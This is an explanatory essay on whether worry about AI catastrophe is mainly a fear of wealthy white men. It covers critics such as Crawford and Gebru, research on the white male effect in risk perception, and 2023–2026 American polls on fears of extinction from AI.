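# Who worries about AI catastrophe: the evidence by gender, race, income and country

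## The claim that AI catastrophe is a fear of wealthy white men

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, company heads, philosophers and campaigners warn that future AI could kill most or all people, or permanently take control of the world from humans. Their critics, many of whom study how technology treats disadvantaged groups, reply that the warning comes from a small, privileged group, and that their privilege explains why they find it so gripping. In short, these critics say AI catastrophe is a fear of wealthy white men in the West. Critics have made versions of this argument since at least 2016 and were still making it in late 2026, with somewhat different targets.

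AI catastrophe means human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death caused by AI. The term excludes discrimination, job loss and invasions of privacy, however serious, because the critics' argument depends on the contrast between such harms and catastrophe. The distinction is a little blurry in places, because some critics list AI weapons among the present harms and weapons can kill on a large scale. But most of the dispute is about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, and there the distinction is clear enough.

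### Crawford's essay and its successors

The best-known version of the claim comes from *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a June 2016 opinion essay in the New York Times by Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft. Warnings from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had by then attracted millions of dollars and a string of conferences, and Crawford called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from what AI was already doing. She wrote that "the loudest voices debating the potential dangers of superintelligence are affluent white men". Perhaps for them, she argued, the biggest threat is an artificially intelligent "apex predator", but for people who already face bias, "the threats are here".

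Her examples of existing threats came from the previous year or so. Google's photo app had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. The newsroom ProPublica had examined software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its main finding, according to the New York Times (2016) essay, was that the software was twice as likely to wrongly mark Black defendants as high-risk, and twice as likely to wrongly mark white defendants as low-risk.

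Crawford was describing the loudest voices in the debate, and her "perhaps" shows that she was guessing at their motives. She did not write that white men in general worry about superintelligence or that other people do not. She concluded that the people who set the terms of the debate were overlooking harms that did not fall on them.

In her 2017 Boston Review essay *Know Thy Futurist*, Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the harms of algorithms, sorted futurists by whether they expect a singularity (a moment when technology improves so fast that it transforms human existence) and whether the future worries them. She described those who expect a singularity and welcome it as mostly "young or middle-age white men" who "have never been oppressed". She described those who expect one and dread it as "majority men, although more women than in the previous group", and found them sympathetic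 but simplistic about current human problems. She placed herself among those who doubt the singularity and worry about algorithms, a group she called "majority women, gay men, and people of color". O'Neil gave no counts and admitted that the scheme was unscientific. Still, the typical rich white futurist in her account is an enthusiast, which fits poorly with the idea that wealth and whiteness produce the fear.

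Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work at Google and now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, directed the claim at effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, described it as "an overwhelmingly white male group" centred on Oxford and Silicon Valley. She went further than Crawford, arguing that the movement now drives the research agenda in AI and, in the name of safety, has set off a race to spread harmful systems. On this view, the fear causes harm directly as well as drawing attention away from other harms.

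With the philosopher Émile Torres, Gebru then named the movement's wider family of ideas the "TESCREAL bundle", which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), Torres wrote that these share a vision of re-engineered humans and trillions of digital people spread across space. The article was about a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Torres estimated that at least 90% of the center's funding came from adherents of the bundle, but acknowledged that not everyone who signed the statement was one. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper that Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents on its website, Gebru and Torres traced the drive to build artificial general intelligence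 (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argued that racism, sexism and class prejudice remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps those people avoid accountability. They urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

Torres also raised an ambiguity that affects any survey about extinction. Most people take the word to mean that *Homo sapiens* dies out, which Torres calls terminal extinction. According to Torres, adherents of the bundle mind only if humanity leaves no successors, or leaves successors that lack something valuable such as consciousness. A member of the public and a transhumanist philosopher might both say that they fear extinction but have different futures in mind. In the most commonly discussed case, though, where a badly designed AI kills everyone and fills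 the world with paperclips, both would lose what they care about, as Torres's own discussion of that example shows.

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin puts more weight on wealth. In *The New Artificial Intelligentsia* (2024), she recalled that headlines such as Crawford's had led her to give a talk in 2016 called "Are Robots Racist?". A mathematician there granted that her concerns mattered, then assured her that AI would eventually show people how to solve them. Harvard's *Future doesn't have to be dystopian, says Ruha Benjamin* (2025) covered lectures she gave that year, in which she saw no reason to trust the wisdom of "tech elites" and said that advocates of AI-powered futures present self-interest as altruism. The Nerd Reich's *'We can call bullshit on their eugenic futures'* quotes her as saying that billionaires who build bunkers against an AI apocalypse are "not reliable stewards of the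 collective good". Her argument is about who should get to plan the future, and it would hold even if the bunker-builders were racially mixed.

By the autumn of 2026 the executives of AI companies had become the main target. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, repeated Crawford's argument about distraction, naming data centers and AI weapons as the neglected harms. Gebru, in Democracy Now!'s interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), called the extinction claims overblown and attributed them to "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She also took up the older theme in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), saying that the people who write the open letters are "usually all men" and that billionaires dwell on such dangers because they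 are "so privileged they can't think of anything else in the world attacking them".

### Whether it matters who holds the belief

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected that none of this settles whether the fear is justified. He replied to O'Neil within days in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017), complaining that she described the class, race and sex of each camp at length but never argued about whether a singularity would happen. He carelessly wrote as if she had dismissed three camps for containing white men who had never been oppressed, when she said that of only one. His main point still holds, because O'Neil called existential risks unlikely and gave almost no reasons, and a forecaster's income doesn't determine whether a forecast about machines is true. Alexander added that such a catastrophe would kill "rich and poor, old and young,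 black and white" alike.

In edited remarks published in HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023), Torres granted that marginalised groups would lose along with everyone else if AGI killed everyone. But Torres argued that they also lose if money goes into preventing hypothetical disasters while their present problems are still ignored, and that elites sign letters about extinction because it would affect them too. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) contains a similar complaint, that talk of future catastrophe steers investors towards philosophers who study future threats, and Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes a tech elite with "enormous power to shape the conversation". So who worries about AI may well affect whose problems get attention. The size of that effect depends on whether preventing catastrophe and addressing present harms compete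 for the same money and attention. Alexander doubted that they do, and pointed to the Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, where organisers interested mainly in superintelligence gave algorithmic bias a good deal of time and the participants endorsed work on both. The critics also need an estimate of the danger itself, because the amount worth spending on prevention depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is.

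### Three claims in one

"AI catastrophe is a fear of wealthy white men" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The **population claim** is that, in the general population, white, male, wealthy or Western people are the most likely to worry about AI catastrophe. Surveys can test this directly, and would support it if men reported more worry than women, white people more than others, the rich more than the poor, or people in the West more than people elsewhere. Equal worry or a gap in the other direction would count against it. The claim could be true for income but false for gender. One reason to expect it to fail is that in US surveys white men tend to rate most hazards as less risky than everyone else does, a pattern known as the white male effect.

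None of the critics quoted above says outright that wealthy white men in general worry more about AI catastrophe than other people do. Torres, in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, cites a poll in which 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, and calls such concerns "not irrational". But some explanations of the fear suggest it. If billionaires fear AI because privilege has spared them every other danger, then comfortable people in general ought to fear it more than people with pressing troubles. The philosopher Stephen Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) argues that equating intelligence with dominance, a habit he connects with the history of eugenics and colonialism, fosters fears of superintelligence. If so, the fear should be strongest where that habit is strongest. If surveys showed no such patterns,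 or the reverse, Gebru's account of a few billionaires and Cave's account of a tradition could still be right, but both would be less useful for explaining why ordinary people worry.

The **advocate claim** is that the people who research, fund or campaign on AI catastrophe are mostly white, male, wealthy or Western. Crawford's "loudest voices" and Gebru's "overwhelmingly white male group" are both versions of it. Testing it requires separate demographic counts of the AI safety workforce, its donors and the signatories of its letters, because the make-up of these groups may differ. The counts also need a baseline. If computer science as a whole is just as male, then a male majority in AI safety reflects where the field recruits and is only weak evidence about who finds the danger frightening.

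The **priority claim** is that only wealthy white men rank AI catastrophe above other problems, whatever other people say when asked about it. Gebru told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk whether climate change was not the real existential risk, and he answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. Two people can both think AI is dangerous and still rank it differently against other problems. Surveys would support the claim if they showed that wealthy white men put AI catastrophe first and hardly anyone else does. Similar rankings across groups would count against it. If almost nobody in any group puts AI catastrophe first, the claim about wealthy white men fails, though critics could fairly say that the advocates' priorities are not the public's.

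Most advocates can be men even if women are more likely to worry about AI catastrophe. People easily confuse advocates with everyone who worries, because advocates are the worried people whom journalists interview. Suppose that in a population of one million, half men and half women, 40% of the men and 50% of the women worry about AI catastrophe, and that 1,000 of the worried become advocates, 750 of them men.

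| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Worried | 200,000 (40%) | 250,000 (50%) |
| Advocates | 750 | 250 |
| Share of the worried who become advocates | 0.375% | 0.1% |

Someone who counted heads at an advocates' conference would find three men for every woman. A pollster who rang people at random would find five worried women for every four worried men. Both would be right. What connects the two results is the rate at which worried people become advocates, which is 3.75 times as high for men:

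ratio of men to women among advocates = ratio among the worried × ratio of joining rates

3 = 0.8 × 3.75

Worried men could join at a higher rate than worried women for reasons unrelated to how much they worry, such as being more likely to have a computer science degree, enough money to change careers, or friends in the field. The advocates are only 1,000 of 450,000 worried people, about one in 450, so their make-up is very weak evidence about the rest. Similarly, the advocates could be evenly split by gender in a population where men worried far more than women, if worried women joined at a higher rate.

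### How pollsters measure worry

Most of the evidence on the population and priority claims comes from surveys, and the form of the question affects the answer. With a prompted question, pollsters name a risk and ask people to react to it. In the poll that Torres cites, for example, respondents heard about a threat to the human race before they said how worried they were. With an open-ended question, pollsters suggest no risk and people answer in their own words, for instance by naming the biggest problem facing the country. Prompted questions tend to produce high figures for many dangers. The same Truthdig article mentions a 2017 survey in which roughly 40% of Americans said global warming had at least a 50% chance of driving humans extinct, yet few people live as though they believed that. Prompted questions can therefore show whether women worry more than men, but they are a poor guide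 to what either would put first. Open-ended questions are better suited to the priority claim, although people may leave out a danger they take seriously because something else came to mind sooner.

A crosstab is a table that breaks a poll result down by gender, income, race or another trait so that readers can compare groups. Its figures are less precise than the headline figures because each group contains fewer people. In a simple random sample of 1,000, the margin of error is about three percentage points. If 120 of those respondents are Black, the margin for them alone is about nine points. With 500 men and 500 women, a gap larger than about six points is unlikely to be due to chance. The ten-point gap in the made-up population would therefore probably show up in one poll, but a three-point gap could easily be noise.

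How pollsters find respondents also matters. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for example because the pollster draws addresses at random from a near-complete list. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers, often recruited online. Pollsters draw respondents from it and then weight them, so that if the panel has too few older women, each older woman's answers count for more. Weighting cannot correct for traits the pollster didn't measure, such as a greater interest in technology among people who sign up for online surveys. This is a particular problem for polls about AI in poorer countries, where people who can be reached online may be richer, younger and more urban than the rest of the population.

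## Research on why white men report less fear of most hazards

If worry about AI catastrophe follows the white male effect, the population claim is wrong about both gender and race. Whether to expect this pattern depends on what causes the effect, which researchers disagree about.

### How researchers found the effect

By the early 1990s dozens of studies had shown that women rate risks higher than men do, but few had compared people of different races. While analysing a national survey on environmental health, Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the Decision Research institute in Oregon, and his colleagues noticed that white men reported less fear of most hazards than other people did. They "just happened to run the data by race and gender", he recalled in Science News' *Risky Business*.

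*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports on a telephone survey of a random sample of 1,512 English-speaking Americans, conducted between November 1992 and January 1993 with a response rate of about 51%. Respondents rated the health risk to the American public from each of 25 hazards as almost none, slight, moderate or high, which the researchers scored from 1 to 4. The hazards included nuclear waste, pesticides, food irradiation, cigarettes, street drugs, suntanning, storms and commercial flights.

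White men's ratings averaged about 2.8 across the 25 hazards, compared with 3.1 for both white women and nonwhite men and slightly more for nonwhite women. The gap between white men and white women was statistically significant for every hazard, and the gap between white and nonwhite men was significant for 20. Nonwhite men and nonwhite women differed significantly only on stress. In this sample, then, the gender gap was mostly a gap between white men and white women. However, the study included only 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women, and it combined Hispanic, Black, Asian and American Indian respondents into one group, so it could have missed a modest gender gap among them.

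Flynn and colleagues then asked whether white men in general gave low ratings or whether a minority pulled the average down. They ranked the white men by average rating and removed the lowest scorers, one at a time, until the remaining white men had the same average as everyone else. They had to remove 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%. Later accounts often give a lower figure, such as the 30% in the abstract of Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000), *Gender, race, and perceived risk*.

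The procedure will find a subgroup like this whenever one group has a lower average, so it doesn't prove that a distinct type of man exists. Counting how many other people scored as low as these 246 men is more informative. Only 15% of white women did, along with 16% of nonwhite men and 6% of nonwhite women. Very low ratings were therefore much more common among white men, but most white men didn't give them, and a third of the people who did were not white men.

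The 246 men were better educated than the rest of the sample (43% had a degree, against 26%), richer (32% had household incomes above $50,000, against 21%) and more conservative (48% against 33%), but similar in age. They were also more likely to trust government and industry to manage the risks of technology (48% against 31%) and to trust the experts and engineers behind nuclear power (63% against 40%). Half of them opposed letting local residents close a nuclear plant that the residents thought was badly run, twice the share among other respondents. Being a white man predicted low risk ratings almost as strongly after the researchers controlled for education, income, politics and several other traits, so these differences explained little of the white male effect.

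These men fit Crawford's description of "affluent white men" quite well, and they were among the least worried people in the country about pollution, radiation and drugs. They weren't asked about superintelligence, but their answers make it hard to believe that being wealthy, white and male makes people fear technology in general. Anyone who thinks it makes them fear AI would need to explain why AI is different.

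Finucane and colleagues returned to the question with a survey designed for it, which Slovic (2013) describes in *Sociopolitical Determinants of Perceived Risk, 1998*. Interviewers telephoned 1,204 adults between September 1997 and February 1998, oversampling African-American, Hispanic and Asian respondents. White men again gave the lowest risk ratings for most hazards, and nonwhite women often gave the highest. But Asian men rated six items lower than white men did, and ratings varied a good deal among the other groups, so the name "white male effect" is slightly misleading. White men also trusted the managers of technology more than other people did but trusted government less, which complicates the earlier finding about trust.

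### Knowledge and biology

Differences in scientific knowledge don't seem to fully explain why white men report less fear. In the 1997–98 survey, people with more education gave lower risk ratings, which is slight evidence that knowing more science keeps people from overestimating small dangers. But gender and race gaps persist among people with equal education, and Flynn and colleagues cite research in which women who worked as physical scientists rated nuclear risks higher than their male colleagues did. Women also rate the risks of AIDS and alcohol higher than men do, and knowledge of engineering is little help in judging those risks.

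Biological explanations hold that women are more alert to danger because they give birth, and a related social explanation attributes this alertness to their role in caring for others. Neither fits the racial data well. If either were the main cause, nonwhite women should have given clearly higher risk ratings than nonwhite men, but in 1992–93 they did not. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) add in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* that African-American men rate risks much as women do, though they are presumably no more disposed to be caring than white men are.

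The 1997–98 survey, which had more minority respondents, weakens this argument. Nonwhite women gave significantly higher ratings than nonwhite men on 10 of 19 hazards by one statistical test, though on only 2 by a stricter one. There may be a general gender difference in addition to whatever sets white men apart. The economist Julie Nelson doubts even that. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2012), she reviewed studies of women's supposed aversion to risk and found that the difference varied greatly in size between settings and did not hold up when experimenters changed the context.

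### Vulnerability and lack of control

Flynn and colleagues favored an explanation based on power. White men run more of the technologies in question and gain more from them than women and nonwhite men do, so they may find the dangers easier to accept. The researchers admitted that their survey could not test this properly.

*Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk* (Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic, 2004) tried to test this explanation with 1,192 respondents from the 1997–98 survey. It combined six questions into a vulnerability score. They covered feeling discriminated against, feeling that one's whole world is falling apart, missing out on economic growth, lacking control over risks to one's health, and the state of one's health and medical care. About half of nonwhite respondents said they often felt discriminated against, compared with about a fifth of white respondents.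 A second score measured how strongly respondents agreed that minority communities suffer more than their share of pollution and lack the political influence to stop it.

People who scored higher on feelings of vulnerability or injustice saw more risk. Satterfield and colleagues compared regression models with and without these two scores to find out how much of the race and gender gaps they explained. The size of a trait's standardised coefficient shows how strongly the trait predicts risk ratings, with zero meaning not at all. Adding the scores reduced it from 0.22 to 0.10 for race and from 0.28 to 0.24 for gender, so the scores accounted for roughly half of the race gap but only a seventh of the gender gap.

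Some other results fit the vulnerability account better. White men who scored high on both measures rated hazards much as everyone else did, though there were only 34 of them. Satterfield and colleagues also cite a study of neighbourhoods with many hazards close by, in which men and women were about equally concerned. But it is unclear what causes what, because an anxious person might both feel that the world is falling apart and rate pesticides as a high risk. It is also puzzling that income predicted almost nothing once the model included vulnerability, education and the other traits, although the vulnerability score already captures part of what it means to be poor.

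If unequal power causes the gender gap, the gap should be small in countries where men and women are more equal. *The White (Male) Effect and Risk Perception* (Olofsson and Rashid, 2011) tested this in Sweden, using a national survey of 1,472 people from the winter of 2005. Swedish men and women did not differ significantly in how they perceived risk. People with foreign backgrounds did see more risk than native Swedes, and the researchers proposed renaming the white male effect the "societal inequality effect". The lack of a significant gender gap fits the prediction, but Sweden differs from the United States in many ways besides gender equality, so a study of one country can't show that equality is the reason.

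The Swedish pattern also depended on the type of risk. Olofsson and Öhman (2015), using two national surveys from between 2005 and 2008, found that men gave lower ratings than women to known risks and dread risks, but higher ratings to controlled ones. Dread risks are those that people regard as catastrophic or beyond their control, and AI catastrophe would presumably be one. Olofsson and Öhman still judged gender to matter less than in the American studies. In a 1993 Canadian study that Flynn and colleagues describe, women gave higher ratings than men to 37 of 38 hazards, all except heart pacemakers.

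### Identity-protective cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues including Slovic offered a different explanation, called identity-protective cognition. This is people's tendency to accept or dismiss claims about danger in ways that protect their standing in a group that matters to their identity. A man who earns respect by running a factory has a motive to doubt that factories do harm, because if everyone believed they did, the state might restrict his business and his neighbours might think less of him. On this theory, the motive shapes what he sincerely believes.

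Kahan and colleagues classified people's outlooks on two scales. Hierarchical people think authority and roles should depend on things like rank and sex, while egalitarians reject this. Individualists think people should fend for themselves, while solidarists (called communitarians in later papers) put more weight on the group's needs. The researchers hypothesized that the white male effect came from white men who are both hierarchical and individualistic, because commerce, industry and guns are important to such men's standing.

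They tested it in 2004 with a telephone survey of 1,844 adults, including an extra sample of 242 African Americans. Respondents first responded to 32 statements that measured their outlook, then to statements about environmental risks, guns and abortion. The detailed figures are in an earlier draft by Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005), *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, which they revised substantially before publication. The table gives the average level of concern about nuclear power, global warming and pollution, with higher numbers meaning more concern.

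| | Hierarchical individualists | Hierarchical solidarists | Egalitarian individualists | Egalitarian solidarists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

Among hierarchical individualists, white men were much less concerned than everyone else, but the difference was not significant among egalitarian solidarists. About half of white men were hierarchical individualists, compared with 31% of white women and around a tenth of Black respondents. Once Kahan and colleagues added a variable for hierarchical white men to their model, race and gender no longer predicted concern in the rest of the sample. However, egalitarian individualist white men were still significantly less concerned than white women with the same outlook, so worldview may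 not fully explain the gap.

The results for guns were similar. Among white hierarchical individualists, men saw guns as much safer than women did, while white egalitarian solidarist men and women gave nearly identical answers. But the gender gap disappeared only after the researchers accounted for individualistic men of every race as well as hierarchical white men.

Abortion was a more demanding test because it threatens the standing of a different group. Kahan and colleagues reasoned that women who take pride in motherhood would lose the most status if abortion became respectable, and so would be the most likely to believe that it endangers a woman's health. Hierarchical respondents, who had worried least about pollution and guns, worried most about abortion, and a variable for hierarchical women accounted for the whole gender gap. Black respondents also saw more danger in abortion than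 white respondents did, but controlling for worldview did not reduce that difference.

If the theory is right, the white male effect should reverse when the supposed danger comes from restricting something these men value. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, asked a national sample of 800 people about the risk that high business taxes pose to Americans' health, safety or prosperity. White men worried more than other people did, and the hierarchical individualists among them again accounted for the difference. In a 2013 survey by the group, hierarchical and individualistic white men also worried more than everyone else about handgun restrictions, government regulation, the decriminalisation of marijuana and privately owned drones. They hardly differed from everyone else on childhood vaccines, which worried almost nobody, or on genetically modified food, which worried almost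 everybody.

These two sets of results come from blog posts and have had less scrutiny than the journal papers, but they support Nelson's important point that white men look fearless partly because researchers have mostly asked them about pollution, industry and disease, rather than about things like taxes, which worry them more.

The theory's weakness is that it can be hard to know in advance whose identity a hazard threatens. Kahan and colleagues made their predictions about guns and abortion before they saw the answers, but it is much less obvious why drones, a private technology, should alarm men who usually defend private technology. Since the theory could explain either alarm or its absence, it needs an independent way to find out what a technology means to people, which is difficult for AI.

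### What each explanation predicts for AI

If knowledge explained the white male effect, men and women who understand AI equally well should worry about it equally. Under this explanation, learning more could raise or lower their worry, since experts disagree about the danger. If biology explained the effect, women should worry more than men within every race and in every country.

The vulnerability account predicts that white men will worry less about AI catastrophe than other people, which is the opposite of the population claim. It also suggests that people with little control over their lives will worry more, and that the gap between men and women will be narrower in more equal countries.

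Powerful people may worry less about extinction, even though it would kill them too, because they trust whoever is supposed to prevent it, just as the men who gave low ratings in 1993 trusted nuclear engineers. The usual pattern can also appear for hazards that don't fall mainly on disadvantaged people. The 1997–98 list included asteroids, and nonwhite women rated all 19 hazards on it significantly higher than white men did. People who felt discriminated against also rated all 19 higher than people who did not.

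Identity-protective cognition could make white men either less or more worried about AI catastrophe. AI is a product of private industry, and a widespread belief that it might kill everyone would justify strict regulation. If people see AI mainly in these terms, the theory predicts that hierarchical and individualistic white men will dismiss the danger, as they do with climate change. White men as a whole would then worry less than average, though those with egalitarian views would not.

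But AI might instead threaten the standing of men who pride themselves on being clever. Pamela McCorduck, a writer who knew many of the field's founders, argued this in a 2019 book, and the Computer History Museum later posted the excerpt, McCorduck (2020), *Panic and Privilege*. She attributed the rush of alarmed books and articles about AI in the mid-2010s to privileged white men who had "always been the smartest one on the block" and now faced something that might be smarter. She borrowed the film critic Laura Mulvey's idea of the male gaze, which holds that films treat women as objects for men to look at and control. McCorduck thought that AI frightens such men when it stops being an object and starts to act for itself.

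The best reason for thinking that AI is an exception to the white male effect is that women and less powerful men are used to being outranked, so a cleverer machine would shock them less. But McCorduck's evidence consists of headlines, anecdotes and her impression that very few women reacted in the same way. This evidence bears more on the claim about advocates than on the claim about the population.

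McCorduck's argument also fits some clever men better than others. A programmer might feel diminished by a machine that writes better code than he does, or he might be proud of having built it. If he is proud, identity-protective cognition would lead him to play the danger down, and O'Neil's white male enthusiasts for the singularity would be easier to understand than its white male pessimists. McCorduck could even be right about a few thousand intellectuals while white men in general worry less than anyone else, because men whose standing depends on being cleverer than the people around them are a small part of any national sample.

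### Data that could separate the explanations

If people see AI as just another industry, the vulnerability and identity accounts both predict that white men will worry less about it. Finding that they do worry less would count against the population claim but would not show why. To tell the two accounts apart, a survey would have to measure people's sense of control over their lives, their worldview, and how much their self-respect depends on their intelligence, and then ask them about AI catastrophe.

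If white men worry less because they feel less vulnerable, most of the gap between them and others should disappear when researchers compare people who feel equally in control. If attitudes toward industry explain the gap, the low worry should come mainly from hierarchical individualists, who should also worry more than others about the harm that *regulating* AI might do. If McCorduck is right, men who prize their own intelligence should worry more than equally secure men who don't, and the difference should be greater for superintelligence than for a risk such as an accident with AI-controlled weapons.

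An even more convincing test would be an experiment that randomly assigns people to read about the same danger, described either as a reason to restrict AI companies or as the arrival of machines that outthink the best human minds. If the identity account is right, the wording should matter a lot, and each version should affect different men, whereas the vulnerability account gives little reason to expect the wording to matter.

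None of the 25 hazards that Flynn and colleagues listed involved AI, and neither did the risks in the 2004 survey by Kahan and colleagues. Newer research covers AI, including polls on extinction and a 2026 PNAS Nexus study of gender and AI risk. But testing for a white male effect requires separate results for white men, white women, nonwhite men and nonwhite women. One breakdown by gender and another by race are not enough, even if both are accurate. Suppose that a country is 80% white and 20% nonwhite, that half of each group is male, and that the shares of people worried about AI catastrophe follow one of these two made-up patterns.

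| Share worried | White men stand apart | Ordinary gaps by gender and race |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 41% |
| White women | 50% | 49% |
| Nonwhite men | 50% | 46% |
| Nonwhite women | 50% | 54% |
| **All men** | **42%** | **42%** |
| **All women** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **All white people** | **45%** | **45%** |
| **All nonwhite people** | **50%** | **50%** |

The left-hand column shows a pure white male effect. In the right-hand column, women worry more than men by the same amount in both races, which a biological account could explain. A pollster who published only the figures in bold would report the same results for both columns.

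To tell the patterns apart, researchers would have to find out whether nonwhite men and women differ by eight points or not at all. To have about an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference, they would need roughly 600 of each. In this imaginary country, that means an ordinary random sample of about 6,000 people, or a smaller sample with extra minority respondents, as in the 1997–98 survey.

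## Polls that ask Americans and Britons about human extinction from AI

In September 2026, nearly three-quarters of American adults told a pollster they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. White men are only about 30% of American adults. Even if all of them shared the concern, more than 60% of everyone else would have to share it too to produce that total. So most worried people can't be white men. The population claim could at most be that white men worry somewhat more than other people do, and testing that requires poll results broken down by race and gender.

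### The polls of September 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Quinnipiac, a university in Connecticut, usually calls randomly selected landline and mobile numbers, as it did for its May survey of 1,316 adults (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Its samples are therefore closer to probability samples than those of most polls on this subject.

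Some people who expressed concern were worried about humans misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who fears that a government will use AI to design a plague can truthfully say that AI threatens human survival, but that fear is different from the fear of superintelligence that Crawford and Gebru had in mind.

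Two weeks earlier, the London firm Public First had surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These total 63%, which the newspaper rounded up to "about two-thirds". Without the "moderate" answers, the total is 37%.

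In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, a weaker fear than extinction. YouGov, a British company that polls volunteers online in many countries, published new figures showing that 61% of American liberals and 44% of American conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity.

All these polls appeared during a burst of publicity, so some of the concern may fade. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of the leading AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, had joined Elon Musk in calling for slower development, and Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". But in the same Quinnipiac survey, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, which suggests that opinion had not shifted sharply. About half of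 Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

### YouGov's question since 2023

For more than three years, YouGov has asked Americans, in nearly the same words, how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". This series is the best guide to change over time. It began in April 2023 with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which had an unusually large sample. YouGov repeated the question that November and included it in a long survey about AI in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

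| | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total concerned | Not concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% | 40% | 13% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% | 47% | 11% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% | 38% | 18% |

Concern in spring 2026 was almost exactly where it had been three years earlier. The small dip in between could be noise.

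Readers complained about the first poll in 2023 because, just before the extinction question, it had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether development should pause. The pause question quoted an open letter on "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people. A few days later YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens. It moved the pause question to the end, dropped the intelligence question, and asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. Only people who had not called extinction by AI impossible were asked how concerned they were about it. The result was again 46%.

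This is reassuring but not conclusive, because YouGov made several changes at once and their effects may have cancelled out. For instance, removing the alarming quotation should have lowered concern, while listing AI beside nuclear war may have raised it.

Answers about the nine causes also suggest that people may tick "somewhat concerned" with very little fear. Two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and the same share about a world war. A pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%) also came ahead of AI, which ranked fifth. But 25% were concerned about an alien invasion, and one person in ten was concerned about all nine causes. When YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

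### How the wording moves the result

Pollsters reported in 2026 that anywhere from 27% to 84% of Americans worry about AI catastrophe. Much of this variation comes from differences in the questions they asked.

| Poll | What respondents had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
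| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agree that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI | 84% |

The lowest figure comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an American magazine. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought extinction likely, though only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Asking whether extinction is likely is a stricter test than asking whether people are concerned about it. A person who gives extinction a 5% chance should say that it is unlikely, yet may reasonably be very concerned, because concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be, and nearly everybody agrees on that.

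Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports an Ipsos poll in which 61% believed that AI could threaten civilization. YouGov's 46% came only a month earlier, but the Ipsos wording is easier to accept. A threat to civilization may fall well short of extinction, and people can believe that something could happen without expecting it to.

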